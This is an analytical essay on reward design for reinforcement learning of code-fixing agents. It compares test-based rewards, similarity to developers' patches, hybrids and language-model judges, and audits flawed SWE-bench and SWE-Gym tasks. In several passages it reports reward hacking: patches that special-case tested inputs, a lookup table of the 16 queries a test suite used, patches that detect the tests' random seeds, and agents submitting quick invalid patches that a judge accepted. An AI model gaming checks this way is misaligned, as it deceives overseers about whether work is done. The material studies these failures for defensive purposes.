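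- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. The tests for one task in Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, and the tests check all three.
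- The other 5.1 percent had various other flaws.

OpenAI chose these tasks because models failed them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4 percent of its 500 tasks, and the true share is higher if any of the unaudited tasks are flawed.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents supervised by humans found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the 731 tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

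False failures seem to be even more common in SWE-Gym, which several teams have used for training. Zhang and colleagues had two language models examine each check in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 tasks. If either model flagged a check as possibly unfair, both wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue but differed from the developers' fix on the flagged detail. The task counted as faulty only if a fix that the model judged reasonable failed the tests. By this rule, 55 percent of the tasks were faulty.

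That figure depends on model judgments of what counts as a reasonable fix. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspect checks without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed that 33 required something that neither the issue nor the code determined. Repairing the tasks provided stronger evidence. When the team added the missing requirement to the issue, Qwen3.5-9B solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. Its average on unchanged tasks was the same when measured again.

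The faults were most common among the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74 percent of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. This may help explain why Together AI saw little improvement when it trained on SWE-Gym, where it was common for every rollout on a task to fail. Partial credit would not solve the problem for a task with a faulty test, because a correct patch would still get less than the full reward.

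Narrow tests also share a weakness with the similarity reward, because both favour patches that match details of the developers' version. A model can pass such a test by remembering the original project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved a Django task whose tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from a later release of Django.

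### Random errors and repeatable ones

Random errors in a reward mostly slow learning down. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a wrong patch passes and $\rho^-$ the chance that a correct patch fails. A correct patch then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the advantage of being correct shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*J* is the share of correct patches that pass the tests minus the share of wrong patches that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes it as the scale of the remaining training signal. If 5 percent of wrong patches pass and 20 percent of correct ones fail, *J* is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, and training still favours correct patches.

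Tests that pass a wrong patch once will usually pass it every time, so a model can learn to produce whatever triggers the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They planted errors in a program that checked sums of decimal numbers, then trained two small models on its verdicts.

When the program rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as when the program made no mistakes. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the program accepted answers that were merely close, it was passing nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving too early. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

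A low initial error rate did not prevent this, because the models could make the error more frequent. But the planted errors were the same for every sum, whereas gaps in real test suites differ from task to task, so a model has less opportunity to learn one trick that works on all of them.

### Training on repaired tests

Three experiments with real programming tasks show how much these errors matter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks from real projects. Zhang and colleagues, led by a different Zhang, did the same after their SWE-Gym audit.

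| | Zhang | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Qwen3.5, 9 billion |
| Training tasks | 250 exercises | 4,889 project tasks | 512 project tasks |
| Runs per version | 5 | mostly 1 | 3 |
| Gain from reducing false passes | 0.20 points | at least 3.6 points | none detectable |
| Gain from reducing false failures | not measured | not measured separately | 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks |

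Zhang trained one version of the model on the original tests, about three per exercise, and another on a separate set of about 105 per exercise. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new exercises, with an upper bound of 0.75 points.

Most of the false passes came from kinds of errors that the model already made before training, and false passes didn't become more common during the 400 training steps. But both versions scored only 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than the starting model, so there was little improvement for faulty tests to undermine. Rajan cites this experiment when discussing harm and makes no separate claim about training.

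Liu and colleagues saw a much larger effect. They found that 5,351 of 17,861 tasks had tests that accepted a plausible wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for most of these, then trained two models on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps. The other never exceeded 55.5 percent, even after 350 steps.

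Every task in that comparison began with tests known to accept a wrong patch, so stronger tests should help less on a typical collection of tasks. The training method may also have increased the harm from false passes. Liu and colleagues stopped using a task once all eight rollouts passed, so false passes could remove a task before the model had learned to solve it. By step 250, training with the original tests had dropped 40.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 29.0 percent with the stronger tests.

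Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately. To reduce false failures, they replaced faulty tasks with audited ones of similar difficulty, a few of which had repaired descriptions. This added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not help. GRPO had learned almost nothing from them, since they almost never produced differing rewards. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved did more harm, because they supplied about a fifth of the groups that GRPO learned from.

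The team then added new tests to 143 of the audited tasks to reduce false passes, and saw no detectable change in the scores. But the new tests caught only about a quarter of the false passes, and the rest still earned rewards. This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' larger gain, which came from a set of tasks that all had weak tests. The evidence for removing false failures is stronger, because it comes from repeated runs and similar gains on two benchmarks.

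### When cheating spreads

All three experiments measured how well the trained models solved new programming tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a different danger in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rajan's summary, a model that learned reward hacking in real coding environments then misbehaved more broadly.

Zhang notes that in the MBPP experiment, by contrast, the wrong programs read as honest attempts and a search found no signs of deliberate hacking. Zhang suggests that the broader misbehaviour depends on the model treating what it does as cheating, which it doesn't do when it makes an honest mistake. The MBPP result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's, and it is no reason to worry less about models that do learn to cheat.

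The wrong patches in SWE-smith's data include both incomplete fixes and deliberate cheats. A patch that omits a security check resembles the MBPP mistakes, while one that detects the tests' random seeds is closer to the behaviour that worried Anthropic. Counting false passes doesn't distinguish the two, even though a few deliberate cheats might do more harm than a larger number of incomplete fixes.

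### Why better tests are hard to write

A new test meant to catch bad patches can easily reject correct ones. When Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block known cheats, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own fix. In one trial, another model acting as judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

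Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWEPatchTest* that tests that pass on the developers' fix often still accept wrong patches or reject other correct ones. The best system they evaluated wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for 59.29 percent of tasks, but its tests also accepted other correct patches and rejected wrong ones for only 9.21 percent.

Checking each new test by running it gives much better results. Rajan later obtained tests that passed on the reference patch and failed on the wrong patch for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. But a test that catches one wrong patch may miss another. Engineers spent 404 hours on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, and Rajan's attacker still beat the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One of its patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but only looked them up in a table of the 16 queries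 the tests used.

Trainers can identify the exercises where false passes are more likely and concentrate their work there. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each exercise from the untrained model and marked the exercises where some solutions passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded rollouts on the marked exercises were false passes, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

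### Special cases and near-copies

The two rewards tend to favour different wrong patches. A test reward can teach a model to write special cases, while a similarity reward can teach it to write near-copies that fail. The running example shows both, using the scores for the new line alone. The advantages are calculated for a group of these three patches.

| New line | Fixes the bug | Test reward | Advantage from tests | Similarity | Advantage from similarity |
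|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if not x < 0:` | yes | 1 | +0.71 | 0.70 | −0.44 |
| `if x in (0, 5):` | no | 1 | +0.71 | 0.64 | −0.94 |
| `if x >= 1:` | no | 0 | −1.41 | 0.90 | +1.38 |

Training on tests reinforces a patch that special-cases the tested inputs as strongly as one that fixes the bug. Training on similarity to a reference patch discourages that special case, but it also discourages a real fix that is written differently from the reference, and it reinforces a near-copy that leaves the bug in place.

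In this case, the test reward's mistake is easier to correct than the similarity reward's. Adding a test that the condition accepts 1 would give the special case a reward of 0 and leave the real fix's reward at 1. Adding tests would not correct the near-copy's similarity score.

The similarity reward's mistake is easier to notice. If the project has tests, the near-copy fails as soon as someone runs them, even if they weren't run during training. The special case passes those same tests, so the trainer won't discover it until someone tries another input or reads the code.

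## Can the two rewards be combined, or replaced by something better?

A hybrid reward combines test results with another signal. For example, it can use tests to determine which patches succeed and similarity only to rank the failures. Wei and colleagues at Meta had trained their model on similarity alone, and Meta published a reward of this kind seven months later.

### Tests first, then similarity

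Meta's FAIR CodeGen team describes the reward in *CWM* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter model that fixes bugs as an agent:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every hidden test passes} \\ 0 & \text{if a test fails and similarity is above } 0.5 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hidden tests are the required tests, which the agent normally can't see. The team used the similarity measure from Wei and colleagues but reduced the score to whether it exceeds 0.5, to avoid rewarding patches with low similarity and to make training more stable.

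In the running example, the hybrid gives 1 to the unusual but correct fix `if not x < 0:` and 0 to the near-copy `if x >= 1:`, which corrects the similarity reward's mistake. It still makes the test reward's mistake of giving 1 to `if x in (0, 5):`, because that line passes the three tests and the hybrid ignores similarity once the tests pass.

The team computes the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows four groups, assuming all rollouts are equally long. A near miss here is a patch that fails the tests but has a similarity above 0.5.

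| Rewards in the group | Mean | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1, −1 | −0.25 | +1.25, +0.25, −0.75, −0.75 |
| 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.50 | +1.50, −0.50, −0.50, −0.50 |
| 1, 1, 0, −1 | +0.25 | +0.75, +0.75, −0.25, −1.25 |

A passing patch always ranks first, but training still reinforces the near miss in the first two groups. If *k* of the *G* rollouts pass and *m* fail with low similarity, a near miss has an advantage of (*m* − *k*)/*G*, which is positive only while the low-similarity failures outnumber the passes. As the model learns to solve a task, training stops reinforcing near misses, so nobody has to decide when to turn off the partial credit.

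Leaving out the division also matters, because it gives the near miss in the second group half as much as the success in the third. Dividing would give both +1.73.

The actual calculation weights each rollout by its length when computing the mean, because long rollouts fail more often. If the two worst rollouts in the first group are twice as long as the others, the mean falls to −0.5 and the near miss gets +0.5 instead of +0.25.

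Ranking passing patches above failing ones doesn't guarantee that training favours the approach that fixes the most bugs. Suppose again that a model passes the tests 50 percent of the time when it designs its own fix and 40 percent when it imitates the developers. Suppose also that a pass earns 1, its failed designs earn −1 because they have low similarity, and its failed imitations earn 0 because they are near misses. Designing its own fix then earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, while imitation earns 0.4. Designing its own fix would earn more only if a near miss earned less than −0.67.

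A model can also get the 0 without attempting a fix. Adding a space to the right line gives a similarity of 0.90, so on a task the model can't solve, a harmless edit in the right place gets the same reward as a serious attempt. The threshold does limit how much the reward encourages imitation, since raising similarity from 0.6 to 0.95 adds nothing to the reward. That weakens one of the team's reasons for the reward, that it leads the model to match the developers' fix more closely. Their other reason, that it helps the model find the bug's location, fits a threshold better.

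*CWM* reports that the similarity term helped in an early ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. It gives no figures for the benefit, so readers can't tell how large it was or whether it exceeded the variation between runs.

### Hints for the hardest tasks

The team also used hints to get a signal from tasks that gave none. Before reinforcement learning, the model had failed every attempt, with at least 32 attempts per task, on 5,700 of the 12,600 tasks. For these, the team put the hidden test in the prompt, which raised the success rate from 0 to about 30 percent. If that rate applied to every task, only about 6 percent of groups of eight attempts would have no success.

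At first, the hinted tasks made up 4 percent of the training mix. After 14,125 steps, the team removed the hints so the model had to solve those tasks from the issue alone. They also began selecting bug-fixing tasks with success rates between 10 and 70 percent, which reduces how many groups have only failed rollouts.

The hints, the task selection and the similarity term all address the same shortage of signal, so one can't tell from the final model how much the similarity term contributed. Hints also carry the risk that a model that can read the test will write a special case to pass it and receive the full reward of 1.

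Repeated supervised training helped too. The team trained an agent by reinforcement learning, collected its successful rollouts, and fine-tuned an earlier model on them. Over three rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30 to 37 to 43 percent. The finished model reached 65.8 percent when it wrote several candidate patches and submitted the top-ranked one.

### Partial credit from the tests

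Test results can provide partial credit without any comparison with the developers' text. In BoostAPR, Li and colleagues scored each patch as

$$r^* = w_{\text{apply}}\, a + w_{\text{test}}\, t - \gamma \min(\eta L,\ r_{\max})$$

where *a* is 1 if the patch can be applied and 0 otherwise, *t* is the share of tests passed and *L* is the size of the edit. The last term is a penalty that grows with the edit up to a fixed limit.

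The penalty discourages needless changes, but it can also rank a broken patch above a working one. Suppose, using invented weights, that a patch earns 0.2 for applying and up to 0.8 in proportion to the share of tests it passes, and that the largest penalty is 0.1. A short patch that passes 98 of 100 tests and loses 0.01 for its length scores 0.974. A long patch that passes all 100 and loses the full 0.1 scores 0.90. Applying the penalty only among equally correct patches would avoid this.

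The team used these scores to train the reward model described earlier. That took fewer than 10,000 test runs, and the reward model then scored 76,800 rollouts during reinforcement learning.

The extra model divides each patch's reward among its edited lines. It was trained on failed tests, using traces of which edited lines the program had run before the failure, or which edited functions if the lines were unclear. If it gives two edits scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the system's formula assigns them 73 and 27 percent of the reward. Adding this model raised the result on SWE-bench Verified from 38.3 to 40.7 percent, and on Java from 19.2 to 24.8 percent. The total reward for a patch stays the same, so the gain comes from how the reward is divided among the edits.

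Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, use fixed steps instead of a continuous pass rate. They train one agent to write a test for an issue and another to repair the code. The test agent's reward depends on what its test does to the buggy code, the developers' fix and up to eight other patches whose correctness the team already knows:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submits no valid test | −0.2 |
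| The test doesn't fail on the buggy code, or doesn't pass on the fix | 0 |
| It does both, with a balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It does both, with a balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| It does both and classifies every other patch correctly | 1.0 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct patches the test accepts and the share of wrong patches it rejects. A test that accepts all the correct patches and rejects three of four wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.875 and earns a reward of 0.5. If the other patches are all wrong, the team sets the share for correct patches to zero. Balanced accuracy then can't exceed 0.5, and every test that separates the buggy code from the fix earns 0.2, however many wrong patches it rejects. A test that takes over eight more turns than the shortest at its level earns half the reward.

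The repair agent's reward also has levels, which depend on whether its patch is valid, whether the patch passes the generated test and the official tests, and whether the agent succeeds on the first try or after a revision.

Faulty generated tests can make a repair agent less successful. The untrained repair agent fixed 61.2 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without generated tests. It fixed 57.3 percent when it revised its patches using tests from an untrained test agent, and 65.3 percent when the tests came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model from OpenAI.

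Training raised the share of generated tests that fail on the buggy code and pass on the fix from 22.2 to 62.2 percent. The trained repair agent fixed 68.3 percent of bugs without generated tests and 72.6 percent with them. Tao and colleagues note that the full system uses more computation than the baseline. The improvement supports training on both repair and test writing, but it doesn't show whether the intermediate rewards helped.

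The BoostAPR results don't settle that either, because the main ablations vary the reward model's input, its training method and how the reward is divided among lines, but not whether a patch gets credit for passing some of the tests. A run with GRPO scored 36.1 percent, compared with 38.3 percent with PPO, but that comparison was designed to test the training algorithm.

Li, Liu and colleagues' study of self-contained programming problems is still the more direct comparison. The pass rate brought no lasting gain there, although it did on Sun and colleagues' puzzles. Bug fixing could differ from both, since most of a project's tests usually pass before anyone edits the code.

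### Judges that don't run the tests

A language model can also replace the test run by judging the patch. Three judges differ in how much information they need:

| Judge | What it reads |
|---|---|
| R4P | The issue and four candidate patches |
| SWE-World's reward model | The issue, the patch, the developers' fix, the relevant code and the tests |
| SWE-RM | The agent's whole session and its patch |

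All three learned from real test results. They reduce the need for later test runs, but they can also learn the tests' errors, such as rejecting correct fixes that use an unexpected name.

Xu and colleagues built R4P for issues with no tests. It reads four patches together and lists the ones it classifies as correct. Comparing patches can expose a mistake that is hard to see in one patch alone. For example, one patch may handle a missing value that another uses without checking.

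The team trained R4P on 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks, starting from six patches per task written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R4P's reward was the share of patches it classified correctly. The starting model was 55.9 percent accurate when it judged patches one at a time and 61.9 percent when it judged them in groups. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 72.2 percent. On the same patches, OpenAI's o3 scored 71.5 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.7 percent.

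About half of the patches in that evaluation were correct, so R4P's verdicts have a signal of roughly 2 × 0.722 − 1 = 0.44 on the scale where perfect tests have 1. The best similarity threshold in Ugare and Chandra's experiment did about as well by the same measure, with 73 percent accuracy. However, the two experiments used different patches, and computing the similarity score required the developers' fix, which R4P doesn't need.

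Xu and colleagues then trained an agent, Mini-SE, using only R4P's verdicts as the reward. The agent could search and edit code but not run it. Training raised its score by 10.0 points to 26.2 percent, and having R4P choose among 16 patches raised it to 32.8 percent. The main experiments don't include the same agent trained on test results, so they show that an agent can improve with R4P's verdicts but not how that training compares with training on tests. R4P took less than a second to judge a patch on two graphics processors, far less than an average test run takes.

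The judge in *SWE-World* reads the tests and predicts their outcome. It reasons in writing, then produces a simulated test report and a verdict of 0 or 1. It needs tests, so it can't score most fixes, which have none. It can score fixes in projects that have tests but won't install, and *SWE-World* collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects without building any of them.

The 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with real test results 75.4 percent of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it accepts about 77 percent of correct patches and 27 percent of wrong ones. If a model solves a task 10 percent of the time, about three quarters of the patches this judge accepts would be wrong. Correct patches would still receive higher rewards on average, so training could improve the model, but more slowly than with accurate tests.

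Training with this judge and with simulated results for the agent's commands raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 52.0 to 55.0 percent, and a 4-billion-parameter agent's from 25.6 to 30.0 percent. Again, the main results have no matching run with real tests. In another experiment, replacing real command results with simulated ones lowered an agent's score from 68.4 to 60.2 percent, even with the best simulator.

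### Adding a judge to the tests

Shum and colleagues compared a judge, tests and a combination of the two in otherwise similar training. Their judge, SWE-RM, reads the agent's session and patch and answers yes or no to whether the issue is resolved. The score *s* is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They combine it with the test result:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

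As in Meta's reward, a patch that passes never earns less than one that fails, but this reward can also differ between two passing patches. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 to the real fix `if not x < 0:`, 0.2 to the special case `if x in (0, 5):` and 0.6 to the near-copy `if x >= 1:`. The rewards are 1.9, 1.2 and 0.6, and the advantages are +1.25, −0.06 and −1.19. With tests alone, the special case would get the same reward as the real fix. The combined reward improves on this only if the judge scores the special case lower than the real fix, which a judge trained on test results may not do.

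The agent trained with both signals scored 54.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the agent trained on tests alone scored 51.8 percent. The judge alone gave faster progress early in training but a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, the percentages were:

| Benchmark | Tests | Judge | Both | Poorly calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
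| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 15.0 |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks. If the two agents got different results on a tenth of the tasks, the gain would be about two standard errors, before counting variation between training runs. The combined reward also beat tests alone on all four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky set of tasks, but it could still have come from a lucky training run, because the same trained agents were used on every benchmark.

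The judge's finer grading may not explain the whole gain. The judge was trained partly on sessions by Claude Sonnet 4, so its scores could carry some information from a stronger model about what good work looks like. The combined reward also penalizes unfinished work, while the paper describes the other reward as using only the fail-to-pass tests.

### Choosing the best patch is not enough

Researchers often evaluate a judge by having it choose the best of several patches, but Shum and colleagues found that this can poorly predict how well the judge works in training. In their experiments, two judges raised an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points when choosing among 32 attempts. An agent trained with the first judge improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

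When scores are used to choose one patch, only the highest-scoring attempt matters. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the attempts, so errors lower in the ranking matter too. The team therefore measured two more properties.

The first is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.095 higher for the judge that trained well. The second is calibration, or how closely scores match actual success rates. If only 60 percent of the attempts with a score of 0.9 are correct, the judge is overconfident by 0.3. The team sorted scores into ten ranges, measured the gap between score and success rate in each, and averaged the gaps, weighted by number of attempts. The better judge's average gap was about a third of the other's.

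The failed judge was worse on both measures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. Both judges were trained on 20,000 examples, but the better judge's examples came from several sources and had two successes for every failure, while the failed judge's came from a single source and had one success for every four failures.

The paper also argues mathematically that a calibrated judge produces, on average, the same update as perfect knowledge of which attempts are correct. That can't be true in general. If a model solves a task half the time, a judge that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the model learns nothing because the scores don't separate correct attempts from wrong ones.

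GRPO also cancels some calibration errors. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give the same advantages as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so it does no harm if a judge is equally overconfident about every attempt at a task. Errors that change the spacing between scores still affect the advantages. If three attempts have success chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 but get scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the ranking is correct, but the middle attempt gets a positive advantage when it should get a negative one.

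In BoostAPR, Li and colleagues trained one reward model only to rank pairs of patches, another only to predict patch scores, and a third to do both. Agents trained with these models scored 38.8, 39.2 and 40.7 percent, respectively. The team suggests that training on rankings alone can leave scores uncalibrated and make reinforcement learning unstable. The differences are small but consistent with the collapse that Shum and colleagues saw.

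A cleaner test would use two judges that rank equally well but differ in calibration. Shum and colleagues nearly produced such a pair by varying the mix of successes and failures in the examples. Equal numbers gave an AUC of 0.782 and an average gap of 0.132, while twice as many failures as successes gave an AUC of 0.789 and a gap of 0.235. If training with the second judge produced a worse agent despite its slightly better ranking, calibration would be the likely reason.

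### How an agent can exploit a judge

An agent can learn to submit bad patches that a judge mistakes for fixes. *SWE-World* trained one agent with a judge that gave its verdict without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, the agent's sessions became much shorter because it had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the judge accepted. Training stayed stable when the judge reasoned first. In a smaller comparison, written reasoning had raised the judge's accuracy from 57.8 to 71.2 percent.

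The sudden drop in session length revealed the problem. Rising reward would not have, because the reward was coming from the judge's mistakes. But an agent that learned to submit long, plausible patches wouldn't show that drop.

Xu and colleagues present R4P's consistency as an advantage. When they asked it for 32 verdicts on each patch, 88.8 percent of patches got the same verdict every time, so at most 11.2 percent got mixed verdicts. But R4P is wrong about 27.8 percent of patches. If the consistency and error figures describe the same patches, at least 16.6 percent got the same wrong verdict 32 times. An agent can learn to exploit errors that repeat, as Egashira and colleagues' experiments showed.

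The team saw no collapse in 300 steps of training, but they warn that a fixed judge may become less reliable as the agent improves and starts writing patches unlike those the judge learned from. They propose checking the judge periodically against tasks with good tests and updating it where it disagrees with the tests. This would take little time compared with testing every rollout. At 50 seconds per test run, checking 200 patches takes less than three hours on one server.

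The judge's input also affects what an agent can exploit. SWE-RM reads the whole session, including the agent's own account of its work, so an agent might learn to sound successful. R4P prevents this by reading only patches. But it is less accurate on short patches, and its developers advise withholding rewards from extremely short ones. That could exclude fixes as small as the two-line Django fix, and it favors longer edits, whereas BoostAPR penalizes long ones.

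### Testing the survey's rule

The survey by Masud and colleagues recommends using tests as the main reward where they exist, and similarity as a supplement or as a fallback where they don't. The evidence supports using tests as the main reward, provided someone has checked them. In BoostAPR, a reward learned from tests beat a text-similarity reward, and Zhang and colleagues trained better agents when they removed tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. The recommendation doesn't cover projects whose tests are wrong.

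There is less evidence for similarity as a supplement to tests. Meta's reward follows the rule exactly, but the claim that it helps was published without figures. Shum and colleagues measured a three-point gain from adding a second signal to tests, but that signal was a trained judge. Unlike a similarity threshold that applies only to failed patches, a judge can lower the reward of a passing patch that looks wrong and recognise a good attempt that differs from the developers' patch.

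Similarity is a better fallback than its weaknesses might suggest. R4P was about as accurate as a similarity threshold, and in Nemotron-Cascade, agents trained with model-judged similarity scored at most 1.1 points higher than agents trained with text similarity. A stronger judge would probably do better, since Claude Opus 4.5 classified 86 percent of Ugare and Chandra's patches correctly. The survey's fallback may be the wrong choice for a lab that can afford to run such a model on every rollout. When tests exist but can't be run, a simulated test report uses information that similarity ignores.

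A lab that uses tests on some tasks and similarity on others also has to decide how much each should count. If it subtracts each group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, four failed patches with similarities of 0.42, 0.44, 0.46 and 0.48 affect training about as strongly as a group with two passing and two failing patches. Subtracting only the mean, as Meta did, keeps small differences in wording from counting as much as a working fix, because the advantages in the similarity group then run from −0.03 to +0.03, while the tested patches, with rewards of 1 and −1, get advantages of +1 and −1.
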